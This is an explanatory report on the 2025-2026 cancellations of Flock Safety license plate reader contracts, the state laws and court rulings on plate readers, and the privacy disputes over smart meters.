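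Flock's statements increased the suspicion. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts. In August 2025 the company admitted to a Denver television station that it had run a pilot program with US Customs and Border Protection, and Langley then acknowledged a second pilot, with Homeland Security Investigations. He conceded that the company had "communicated poorly". Flock says both pilots have ended.

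Also in 2025, a Texas sheriff's deputy searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had reportedly had a medication abortion. A sheriff's officer wrote in a report that the search was for the woman's safety, citing the amount of blood in her home, according to CAI (2026), a Massachusetts public radio station. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) instead attributes the search to a request from the woman's abusive partner. Its publisher, the Institute for Justice, is a public interest law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, so it is not a neutral source. Either way, cities in states where abortion is legal learned that their cameras could be used in such a search.

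Other cities found that they had been sharing data without knowing it. Santa Cruz, whose records had been open to agencies outside California, voted 6 to 1 in January 2026 to end its contract. Officials in Hillsborough, North Carolina, objected to contract language that seemed to let Flock give data to any government on a "good faith belief" that this was necessary. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access. Five Wisconsin agencies cancelled together in September 2026 after learning that their data had gone out of state, according to the Institute for Justice's list of cancellations (2026).

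Reports of officers tracking people they knew came from all kinds of places. The *Washington Post* counted more than 50 officers implicated in misuse. The Institute for Justice keeps a broader log that also includes wrongful stops and other errors. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reported that the log held 170 incidents in late August 2026, 57 of them in Georgia. By early December, the log held 279.

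A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer on 100 felony counts. The officer allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 alleged searches. Police in San Jose, California, fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser, but prosecutors brought no charges.

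These cases came to light because Flock logs every search, which supports the company's claim that its system is accountable. But the logs only help if somebody reads them, and in several departments the investigation began only after reporters asked about odd patterns. That is probably one reason the database grew so fast in the fall. Officers also entered reasons that nobody could check. In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la".

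Wrongful stops can happen even when everyone follows the rules. In Los Angeles, a city inspector general's audit alleged that over two months police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had mistakenly flagged as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). In Lexington, Kentucky, officers came to a couple's home at night with guns drawn after a camera confused their truck with one from a road rage incident. Cumberland, Rhode Island, ended its contract after someone sued over a false arrest linked to the cameras.

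Flock at first treated its critics as enemies. Langley called DeFlock "terroristic" in a September 2025 interview, and the next month he told customers in an email that they and the company were under "coordinated attack". Jim Williams, the police chief in Staunton, Virginia, replied that local residents were asking reasonable questions and that this was "democracy in action". The city published the exchange a few days later in its press release announcing the end of its contract.

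### Counting the cancellations

Counts of cancellations vary by source. In February 2026 NPR found at least 30 places that had deactivated cameras or cancelled contracts since the start of 2025. By July the ACLU had counted more than 55 in the past year, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026). NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* put DeFlock's count in late August at about 100. By then Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had counted 214 since 2021, including 90 in August, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

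| Counted by | Period | Total | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFlock | To late August 2026 | About 100 | Deactivated cameras, rejected deals, canceled contracts |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to August 2026 | 214 | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284 | Canceled or unrenewed contracts, but no pauses or changes of vendor |

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* dates each entry by the vote, the announcement or the first press report, so the cameras may still have been running on that date. The Institute for Justice has the highest total despite using the strictest definition, mainly because its list runs almost two months later. About 200 of its 284 entries date from August 2026 or after. About 90 are for September and about 30 for the first three weeks of October, so cancellations may have started to slow, though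 late reports could raise the October count.

Even the strict list includes Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, twice, each for a single decision. Some entries are for trials that ended early or cameras that nobody had installed yet. Los Angeles does not seem to be on the list. The city's police announced in July that they would not renew with Flock because of a dispute over who owned the data, but they were still negotiating weeks later.

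The 284 governments on the list equal a little under 6 percent of the 5,000 agencies Flock had in February, and a little under 5 percent of the 6,000 communities it reported in December. Both percentages are rough. The list counts governments, while Flock counts agencies or communities, and one government can contain several agencies. The list includes places that never turned on a camera and leaves out those that moved to a competitor. It also counts a village with a few cameras the same as El Paso, Texas, which shut down 150. The list stops in October, before San Diego's vote, while Flock's December total includes any customers it gained during the year.

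Langley told NPR in August that Flock would add seven times as many customers in 2026 as it lost. The company's later decisions suggest that the backlash hurt more than a 5 percent loss implies. In October it cut its headcount by 18 percent through voluntary departures. On December 2 it announced that it would lay off about 28 percent of the remaining staff (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). Investors had valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April, and it had presumably hired for much faster growth.

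### The Texas and Florida orders

Two states with Republican governors restricted license plate readers in late August 2026. On August 28, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. The *Texas Tribune* was about to report that a state agency had quietly spent at least $30 million, raised from a tax on car insurance, on a network of them. On August 31, the Florida Department of Transportation revoked all permits for license plate readers on the land alongside state highways, barred new ones, and gave owners 30 days to remove the devices. Governor Ron DeSantis had complained that a drive to a roadside store was "none of the government's damn business".

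Florida's order covers every manufacturer, but only on state highways. *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, EFF, 2026) points out that it does not apply to cameras on city streets, county roads, driveways and shopping center parking lots. Texas cities and counties can still buy cameras with local, federal or private money.

Both orders had effects beyond what they required. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras, Hewitt cancelled its contract because the state funding had ended, and the sheriff of Stephens County dropped a plan to install cameras. In Florida, several sheriffs ended their contracts, although they could have kept cameras on roads other than state highways. Some may have been looking for a reason to leave, and others may have had most of their cameras on state highways.

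Both orders were pauses, however forceful they sounded, because neither came from a legislature and a governor could withdraw either one without a vote.

### Why one exit leads to another

In October 2026 the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would not renew its Flock contract when it expires in July 2027. The mayor said this was because the cameras had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. Neighboring Henrico County voted the same month to end its contract early.

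The mayor's reasoning follows from how the network works. Suppose ten neighboring departments each own 20 cameras and share everything. Each pays for 20 cameras but can search 200. If four departments leave, the other six can search only 120 while their bills stay the same, so each searchable camera costs them two-thirds more. Some of the six may then decide the cameras are no longer worth the money or the complaints. They would still have the national network, but cameras in distant states probably help little with an ordinary local burglary.

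Few other places gave this reason, and most of the decisions on the list seem to have spread through news and politics. Springfield, Oregon, canceled its contract after revelations in neighboring Eugene. The police chief of Kewaskum, Wisconsin, cited pushback throughout the county. The chief in Menasha, Wisconsin, said that Flock's conduct toward other cities had "greatly diminished my trust". The sheriff of El Paso County, Colorado, was concerned about the future of Flock's program, and each new cancellation makes that concern more reasonable.

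Opposition to the cameras crossed party lines. Gioino reported that Tempe, Arizona, where most voters back Democrats, turned off its cameras on August 26, and that Republican-leaning Cave Creek followed three hours later. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill against Flock, and Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of the company.

### The police case for the cameras

Police value the readers most for finding stolen cars and suspects. After a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University in December 2025, license plate readers helped investigators find the suspect's body at a storage facility in New Hampshire. A national search is particularly useful when a suspect leaves the state, and police would lose that ability if each city could search only its own cameras.

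Flock says its cameras helped close roughly a million investigations and locate about 10,000 missing people in a year. "Helped" could mean that a camera identified a killer or that an officer ran a plate in a case that was already nearly solved. The figures also don't show how many of the cases police would have closed without the cameras. Estimating that would require comparing similar cities with and without them, or one city before and after it installed them.

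Local officials disagree about the readers' results. Flagstaff's deputy police chief, Collin Seay, called the readers "such a valuable piece of technology" shortly before the council voted to remove them. Salida, Colorado, canceled its contract for lack of results, and the sheriff of Bland County, Virginia, cited a low recovery rate for stolen vehicles. Officials on either side have a reason to describe the results in a way that supports their position.

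Tempe cancelled its contract even though the city said the cameras had helped solve crimes and its own monthly audits had found no misuse. Mayor Corey Woods concluded that "the risk of misuse is too great". A Flock spokesperson replied that without the cameras, cases would take longer to solve and some victims might wait indefinitely for justice. The cancellations could help settle this argument, since researchers can now compare hundreds of places that dropped the readers within a few months with similar places that kept them. The comparison will be imprecise, though, because neighboring departments' cameras still record many of the same cars.

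### After the contract ends

A canceled contract ends one city's dealings with one company. Unless the council also passes a law, the city can sign a new contract at any time. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, canceled a Flock contract one day after approving it, and a council could reinstate a canceled contract just as quickly.

A city can undo a cancellation by buying readers from another company. Axon and Motorola Solutions sell license plate readers, and Denver and Longmont, Colorado, signed with Flock's competitors in 2026. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to convert, but the company would not say how much business it had gained. Matthew Guariglia of the EFF told NPR that such cities were "just replacing one color of camera for another".

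Switching vendors takes a city's license plate data out of Flock's national database, which answers some of the complaints. But it does not stop an officer from looking up a former romantic partner, and if enough neighboring cities choose the same new vendor, they can rebuild a shared network. Several cities anticipated these problems. Tempe said it would not seek another vendor. Englewood, Colorado, rejected a proposal to install Axon's cameras, and Albany, California, voted against Motorola's.

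Other cities have only covered their cameras. Lincoln Park, Michigan, put black plastic bags over its cameras in the fall of 2026 while its council considered what to do. Sheboygan, Wisconsin, and Bastrop, Texas, bagged theirs about a week before their councils voted to let the contracts lapse. Covering the cameras is therefore sometimes a first step toward removing them, but the Institute for Justice leaves out places that only paused, so its list can't be used to count the cities that later uncovered their cameras.

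Letting a contract lapse can take a long time. The contract in Richmond runs until July 2027, and the one in Blaine County, Idaho, runs until March. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, deactivated its cameras immediately instead of waiting for its contract to expire, also in 2027.

Residents of a city that cancels its license plate reader contract can still be recorded by cameras that others operate. After Asheville, North Carolina, voted to end its contract, cameras belonging to other local governments remained inside the city limits. The city of Newburgh dropped Flock, but the neighboring town of the same name kept it. The city's detectives may be able to ask the town to run a search. Police in Austin, which let its Flock contract expire in June 2025, asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches.

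Fewer places have adopted rules on license plate readers. Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned the readers when they canceled their contracts. El Paso barred city officials from installing them again without council approval, and the Los Angeles police commission now requires public input and a vote on any new contract. In Troy, New York, the council overrode the mayor's veto in October to restrict the readers, as WAMC's *Troy council overrides mayor's license plate camera law veto* (2026) reported. Quincy, Massachusetts, gave its councilors more oversight of them in November, according to Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026).

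New Bedford switched off its Flock cameras in August 2026, and in September the city council passed a temporary ordinance to keep them off (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). Councilor Shane Burgo did not want a permanent ban and hoped for "tangible" regulation in the following months. Also in September, a New Bedford police sergeant faced possible criminal charges for allegedly using Flock to track current and former girlfriends.

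Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed the ordinance. The administration was already ending the contract. It had given Flock notice on October 8, and the contract expired on November 12 (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*). But Mitchell wanted to keep the option of using plate readers under conditions and proposed a separate ordinance that could be "the national model". An ACLU lawyer disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*).

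On November 25 the council overrode the veto by 8 votes to 3, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. Mitchell complained that the council had thrown "the baby out with the bathwater", according to Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). Because the cameras are off and the contract is over, the ordinance mainly stops the city from signing with Flock or a similar company again, which a cancellation cannot do. The ordinance is temporary, so it counts as a pause unless the council makes it permanent or replaces it with lasting conditions.

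A ban on license plate readers in Providence, Rhode Island, may not take effect. By December 5 the city council had passed it by 9 votes to 3, but the mayor had promised a veto, according to News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026). An override would take 10 votes, one more than the ban received.

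## License plate reader statutes and court rulings

A council that cancels a license plate reader contract can sign another one the following week. A state law is harder to undo and covers every police department in the state, and a constitutional ruling would bind legislatures too. The backlash against Flock has led to new laws in several states in 2026, most of them modest, and to a ruling in which a federal judge threw out evidence from a Flock search. Nearly every other court has ruled the other way.

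### Laws older than the backlash

American police have used license plate readers since 1998 (Schwartz and Alajaji, *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*, 2026). States began regulating them in 2007, and at least 23 had done so before Washington did in 2026 (Government Technology, *Washington State Is Poised to Rein in License Plate Readers*). By November 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 28 such states (State of Surveillance, *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*, 2026).

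State laws differ widely in how long agencies may keep license plate records. New Hampshire police must delete a record within three minutes unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for. An officer there can learn that a stolen car has just gone by, but cannot look up where an ordinary driver was last Tuesday. Arkansas lets state agencies keep records for 150 days.

New Hampshire's rule needs little supervision because it leaves no data for a federal agent to request or an officer to misuse later. It has been in force for more than five years and comes closest of all the plate reader statutes to a lasting rule. It does not protect New Hampshire drivers in Massachusetts, where other departments' cameras record them.

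### California's 2015 law

California's law, which took effect in January 2016, requires agencies that use plate readers to publish a policy. They may share the data only with other public agencies, which the law defines as state and local bodies in California. That excludes federal agents and police in other states. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $2,500.

Many police departments did not follow SB 34, California's license plate reader law. In 2020 the state auditor examined four agencies and found that none had met all of the law's requirements. Other departments sent records out of state for years, and an Assembly committee was still criticizing misuse in 2023.

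Private groups enforced California's 2015 license plate reader law before the state did. In 2021 the ACLU and the EFF helped residents of Marin County sue their sheriff, who agreed the next year to stop sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. In October 2023 Attorney General Rob Bonta told police departments that the law forbade such sharing. In 2025 he sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego that had refused to stop.

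The right to sue did little in the meantime, because drivers have no way of knowing that a department in another state has looked up their plates. Flock may have done more by switching off national searching for its California customers, since a department can no longer break the law by leaving that setting on, though Flock could reverse the change.

The law was not followed for most of its first decade, and attempts to strengthen it have failed. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required random state audits and the deletion of some data within 60 days, arguing that it could impede criminal investigations. CalMatters reported that another bill died in 2026, the fifth such failure.

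### The 2025 laws

Legislators in at least 16 states introduced bills on plate readers in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one, according to WTOP's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader*. Arkansas's law expanded who may use the cameras, allowing businesses and landowners to do so if they delete the data after 60 days.

Virginia's stricter law limited data retention to 21 days, barred police from sharing data with agencies outside Virginia, and required audits. Officers may search the data only when they reasonably suspect a crime, are looking for a missing or endangered person, or have an alert for a listed vehicle. Governor Glenn Youngkin asked for a 30-day limit. The House of Delegates refused by 47 votes to 46, and Youngkin signed the bill unchanged, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine.

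The limits are looser in practice than they sound. Norfolk's police cut retention from 30 days to 21 to comply, but records an officer has downloaded can be kept longer. The reasonable suspicion rule depends on officers recording a real reason, and Norfolk's officers often typed entries such as "cj".

### The 2026 laws

A bill to regulate license plate readers failed in Washington State in 2019. In October 2025, University of Washington researchers reported that the US Border Patrol had searched the Flock databases of at least 18 police agencies in the state. At least eight local governments then switched off their cameras, and the legislature returned to the subject with the Driver Privacy Act, which became law on March 30, 2026.

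The original version of Washington's Driver Privacy Act would have required police to delete data after 72 hours and limited the cameras to felony investigations. The final version is weaker. It lets police keep data for 21 days and use the cameras to investigate gross misdemeanors, which are less serious crimes. The American Immigration Council's *Washington Enacts the Driver Privacy Act* notes that advocates saw 21 days as a compromise, barely shorter than the earlier norm of 30. The law bars using plate data for immigration enforcement, for tracking people who seek protected health care, and for monitoring activity that the Constitution protects. Police need a warrant to get data from a private vendor, but not to search data from their own cameras. Vendors that break the law can be sued.

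Oregon included its license plate reader rules in a broader public safety bill, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026). The American Immigration Council's *Oregon Regulates Automatic License Plate Reader Data* describes a 30-day retention limit, mandatory audits, and a right for individuals to sue private companies that improperly sell or use the data.

Connecticut passed a license plate reader law after the news outlet CT Insider found that out-of-state agencies had searched the state's Flock data thousands of times for reasons such as "ICE". Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 5, according to Stop Flock's *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*. The law limits how long data can be kept and allows Connecticut police to share it only with Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island, on reciprocal terms. It also covers public agencies other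 than the police, according to *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026), written for the state legislature.

Kentucky's law, enacted on April 10, allows license plate reader data to be kept for 90 days, or longer if it is part of a criminal or insurance investigation, according to BillTrack50.

| State | Limits on use or sharing | Main means of enforcement |
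|---|---|---|
| Virginia (2025) | Listed purposes only; no sharing outside Virginia | Audits |
| Washington | Listed crimes and missing people; no immigration use | Lawsuits against vendors |
| Oregon | Lists of permitted and prohibited uses | Audits; individuals can sue companies |
| Connecticut | Sharing with three nearby states only; none for immigration, abortion or gender-affirming care cases | State attorney general |
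| Kentucky | Limits on use and on sale of data | Published police policies |

The strongest provisions respond to the scandals' revelation that other agencies were searching local data. Connecticut's is the most direct because it closes the network to most of the country. But if New York shares its plate data with a federal agent, the agent may still find Connecticut drivers there without involving Connecticut.

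None of these laws does much about a local officer who looks up a former partner. An audit may catch the officer afterward, as happened through Flock's logs in Lufkin, Texas. Washington and Oregon allow lawsuits, but these are aimed at companies. Illinois's biometric law also targets companies, and most American police can still search Clearview AI's database.

In October, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have the state's consumer protection officials regulate private plate readers but exempts police networks, according to Crow's Nest's *New York passes license plate reader bill* (2026). The bill may help against parking companies and stores, but it would not affect the searches that started the controversy.

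It is too early to judge any of the 2026 laws, and none can count as a lasting rule before 2031. California's example suggests watching who enforces them in the first few years.

### Why Flock wants regulation

Flock supports state rules on plate readers as long as police do not need a warrant to search. The company has lost customers over privacy, so it has an interest in a law that lets mayors tell residents the cameras are now regulated. The limits also place little burden on Flock. Since August 2026 it has deleted records after seven days by default, a third of the time that Virginia and Washington allow.

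A new law in Washington made it easier for cities to keep their plate readers. Judges had ruled that the images were public records, and Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley turned off their cameras after a man sued for the footage. Everett turned off its 71 cameras in February 2026, one day after a similar ruling. Mayor Cassie Franklin said the city would wait for lawmakers to create a "legal framework", and worried that stalkers could request the images. The new law exempts the footage from public disclosure, which removed the legal problem that had led Everett to shut off its cameras. Residents and reporters also lost a way they had used to find out what the cameras recorded.

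Critics of bills in Texas similarly object that rules for the readers would make them permanent, at a time when Governor Greg Abbott has cut off state money for Flock and several cities and counties are giving up their cameras. The argument has some force in a state where use of the cameras is already declining, but less in a state like Kentucky, where the likely alternative to a weak law was no law.

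The EFF says cities should not buy the cameras at all. If cities do buy them, its lawyers want states to require a warrant for searches of stored plate data (Schwartz and Cao, *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data*, 2026). Legislatures have shown little interest so far.

### Congress

Around the time of the October court ruling in Oklahoma, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban license plate readers, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

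A federal ban is unlikely to become law even if Democrats control Congress. President Trump could veto it, and police organizations in every state would oppose it. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of Flock suggests some Republican interest in limits, but Congress could also pass a law that is weaker than Connecticut's and preempts it.

### The constitutional question

The Fourth Amendment applies only if the police have carried out a "search". To decide that, a court asks whether they intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. People have little such expectation on a public road, where anyone can see their car. The harder question is whether that changes when the police can see where the car has been over the course of a month.

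In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in travel from one place to another. Officers in that case had hidden a radio beeper in a container and followed it by car. The Court left open how it would treat "dragnet-type law enforcement practices".

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to, about 101 locations a day. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and normally required a warrant, because the records revealed the whole of the suspect's movements. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* stresses that the justices called the ruling narrow and did not question conventional tools such as security cameras.

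In June 2026 the Court extended this protection to geofencing in *Chatrie v. United States*. In a geofence search, police ask a technology company which phones were near a crime scene, so the data covers many innocent people. A majority found that the Fourth Amendment limits these searches too.

As a tracking tool, a plate reader falls somewhere between a beeper and a phone. It records only cars, and only when they pass a camera. But unlike officers following a beeper, it records every passing car, and the police can go back through the records later.

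### Norfolk

Two Virginia drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued Norfolk in 2024 with the help of the Institute for Justice. Their case tested whether a city may run a network of license plate readers at all. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the city's Flock cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. The police had never looked up either driver outside the lawsuit.

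In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city on January 27, 2026. He found that the two plaintiffs could sue because the license plate cameras had recorded them, but that neither the photographs nor the searchable database amounted to a Fourth Amendment search. He reasoned that a single photo of a license plate does not invade privacy because the law requires drivers to display the plate, and that the database would invade privacy only if it revealed all or nearly all of a person's movements.

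On that point, the judge relied on how little the cameras recorded. Norfolk had 176 cameras, but many stood at the same intersections, so they covered only 75 places in a city of 66 square miles. The system recorded the plaintiffs' full plates two to three times a day on average, 30 to 50 times less often than the phone in *Carpenter* was located. When there were several sightings in a day, the sightings were typically miles apart and 45 to 50 minutes apart. The two drivers were among the 5 percent whom the cameras recorded most.

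The plaintiffs' best precedent was a 2021 ruling by the Fourth Circuit, which also covers Norfolk, against Baltimore's police. The police had flown planes over the city and photographed about 90 percent of it for some 12 hours a day, keeping the images for 45 days. People appeared only as dots, but the police could follow each dot. Davis compared Norfolk's view to Baltimore's covered by a black sheet with 75 holes punched in it.

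The plaintiffs answered that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, such as doorbell video. The judge replied that the more ordinary police work an officer needs to reconstruct someone's movements, the less of the tracking comes from the cameras. This is a fair reading of the Baltimore decision, where the planes themselves recorded the routes. But the standard is demanding, because a few sightings near a clinic or a mosque can reveal something private even if the rest of the week is blank.

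Davis did not give Norfolk permanent approval. On when plate readers would become too intrusive, Davis's answer for Norfolk was "not today", and a footnote in the ruling left open that a camera on every corner might change the result. Davis also treated Virginia's 2025 law as some evidence that the public accepts plate readers within the law's limits. This gives Flock another reason to favor statutes that don't require a warrant, since each one can help defend the cameras in court.

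### Oklahoma

Judge Sara Hill considered a case in which an officer had searched for a particular driver. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, noticed a Mazda SUV with California plates on a highway. He looked up the plate in Flock's national network, giving "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons. According to Reason, he had not yet seen a violation and had no grounds for an investigation. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month.

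The deputy then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle. Accounts differ on whether the traffic offense was following another car too closely (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*) or changing lanes without a signal (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*). Alaniz gave Kyle a warning, said that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking, and held her to wait for a police dog when she refused a search. Officers found a large amount of methamphetamine.

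On October 1 Hill excluded the evidence. She called Flock's network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" and ruled that the deputy had needed a warrant to search a month of Kyle's movements. Hill accepted that the cameras reveal less than a phone does. But she reasoned that phones also travel through public places where anyone can see their owners, yet the Supreme Court has protected phone records. She was troubled that police could record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and use the information for any purpose.

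The two judges considered similar amounts of data, so they disagree mainly about the law. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, slightly less than the Norfolk drivers' average. Davis asked how much of a person's life the records captured, and found that two sightings a day captured far too little. Hill gave more weight to how the police had collected the records and how freely they could use them. She could also draw on *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided five months after the Norfolk ruling.

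Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice told Smalley that he expected the ruling to be "the first of many to come". So far it is an exception. Hill acknowledged that nearly every court, including three other federal courts in Oklahoma, had decided the other way, and her ruling does not bind any of them.

### San Jose, Alabama and the other cases

On October 2, the day after Hill's order, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit that challenged San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution. The plaintiffs had seemed to have a stronger legal basis than the drivers in Norfolk, because California's constitution expressly protects privacy and has its own limit on searches. *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* (Harper, 2026) describes a similar approach that the Kansas Justice Institute is trying against Wichita. A state constitution can protect people more than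 the Fourth Amendment does, but judges in Washington State have also rejected the comparison between plate readers and phone tracking.

Defense lawyers soon cited Hill. In Alabama, a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex asked a federal court to exclude evidence from a Flock search. Judge Bill Lewis refused in late November, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He reasoned that the cameras provide only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment, and that a court must judge the system as it is now, without guessing at what Flock might build.

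That last argument can be hard to answer in any single case, because each defendant challenges the network as it stood on the day of the search, and the court can leave a larger network for a later case. Even some judges who sided with the police have found the question difficult. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called it "close and difficult."

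More rulings are coming. A man tied to five armed robberies in North Texas filed an appeal in October arguing that the use of Flock cameras violated his constitutional rights, according to Jones (2026), in *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*. Most people who challenge these searches are defendants like him, because innocent drivers seldom learn that an officer has looked them up. Judges may be reluctant to write a new rule that frees someone who is probably guilty.

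### What an appeal could settle

The Norfolk case is before the Fourth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Virginia, Maryland, West Virginia and the Carolinas. In *Opening Brief of Appellants*, Soyfer and Frommer (2026) ask the judges to look beyond the number of sightings. They argue that plate readers share the features that mattered in *Carpenter*, since the cameras let police infer intimate habits and reconstruct the past, and are much cheaper than having officers follow people. They also argue that watching every driver without suspicion would have counted as an unreasonable search when the Fourth Amendment was written.

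A win for the drivers would have the broader effect, because it could stop Norfolk from building the database without warrants. But the police never searched for Schmidt or Arrington, so the judges might rule narrowly, holding that taking and storing the photos is lawful and leaving targeted searches for another case. They could also send the case back to Davis to reconsider in light of *Chatrie*.

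An appeal in Kyle's case would go to the Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma and five other states. As of October 7 the authorities had not said whether they would appeal, though Flock expects them to and expects the ruling to be overturned. Kyle's case directly raises the question of targeted searches, but here too an appeals court could avoid answering it. Hill also found that the deputy had held Kyle too long after the warning, and the court might uphold her decision on that ground without ruling on the Flock search.

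*Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit took up Illinois's license plate cameras in the fall. If two federal appeals courts disagree about such cameras, the Supreme Court will have a strong reason to step in, and its ruling would apply in every state.

Even a warrant rule would probably leave much of the system in place. Hill objected to searching a long history, so police could most likely still get an instant alert when a stolen car passes a camera, and detectives with good evidence against a suspect could get a warrant. The rule would hinder the searches that officers run on a hunch. Experts told Smalley that this would make the cameras considerably less valuable to police, which suggests that such searches are common.

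Although it is only a default, Flock's shorter retention period may weaken the constitutional challenge before any appeals court rules on it. If the network had kept only seven days of records in May, and Kyle's sightings were spread evenly over the month, the deputy would have found about a dozen instead of more than 50. A judge who counts sightings, as Davis did, would be even less likely to call the deputy's lookup a search.

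## Smart meter opt-outs and data rules

Many households can refuse a smart meter, whereas drivers cannot keep their cars out of a city's license plate readers. Electricity companies began installing smart meters in large numbers in the late 2000s, and protests followed in North America and Europe. The usual response was to keep the meters as the default but let households opt out. Some governments also restricted what utilities may do with the readings. These rules drew less attention than the opt-outs but cover far more people.

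### What a smart meter records

A traditional meter keeps a single running total of the electricity a home has used, which somebody reads once a month or less often. A smart meter records consumption at short intervals, often every 15, 30 or 60 minutes, and sends the readings to the utility over a radio or wired link. This saves the utility the cost of meter readers and lets it respond to power cuts more efficiently and charge more when demand is high.

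A smart meter that records usage every 15 minutes takes 96 readings a day, or 2,880 in a 30-day month. In a hypothetical home where the refrigerator and a few devices on standby draw a steady 200 watts, that load alone would produce readings of 0.05 kilowatt-hours, and a higher reading would mean that something else was on.

| Weekday time | Reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 a.m. | 0.05 kWh | Everyone is asleep |
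| 6:45 a.m. | 0.30 kWh | Lights, kettle and toaster |
| 11:00 a.m. | 0.05 kWh | Nobody is home |
| 6:15 p.m. | 0.65 kWh | A 2,400-watt oven |

A month of these readings would show when the household gets up, leaves and cooks. Ten days in a row at 0.05 kWh would suggest an empty house, which could help a burglar. Longer intervals hide some of this. If electricity use stayed low for the rest of the breakfast hour, an hourly reading would be 0.45 kWh instead of 0.20, which would show that somebody was up but not what they had switched on.

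Smart meter readings reveal more about a household when they are taken more often. Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, describe research that used readings taken every few minutes or seconds to identify individual appliances and, for long programs such as films, what was on television. Few utilities collect household readings that often, but less frequent readings can also be sensitive. Cuijpers and Koops point out that a household's pattern of use could suggest its members are observing Ramadan.

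### Health, bills and privacy

Privacy was only one of the complaints. Many people feared that the meters' radio signals would make them ill, and others expected higher bills. In *Smart meters and public acceptance*, the sociologist David Hess (2014) examined opposition websites in the United States and Canada, using a list compiled by a group that campaigns on electromagnetic fields. Of the 75 sites that gave reasons, 31 cited health as their only or main concern. The other 44 combined health with issues such as privacy, cost, fire and theft.

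Seven of the groups were clearly right-wing and focused on privacy and government intrusion. Some believed the meters were part of a government plan to spy on people at home. The founder of a Houston group used a gun to stop an installer from entering her property.

Hess also read newspaper coverage from 2010 to 2013 in seven states and British Columbia. Of the 120 articles that discussed public concern, 94 mentioned health, 39 cost and 38 privacy. The website list probably overstated the health concerns because of who compiled it, but the newspapers also mentioned health more often than privacy. So did the comments Michigan's utility regulator received, 77 percent of which raised health and 49 percent privacy.

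Health agencies have generally found no established harm from radio signals as weak as those from smart meters. Hess took no position on the science and treated the fear as a real political factor. A campaign based on privacy alone would have been much smaller.

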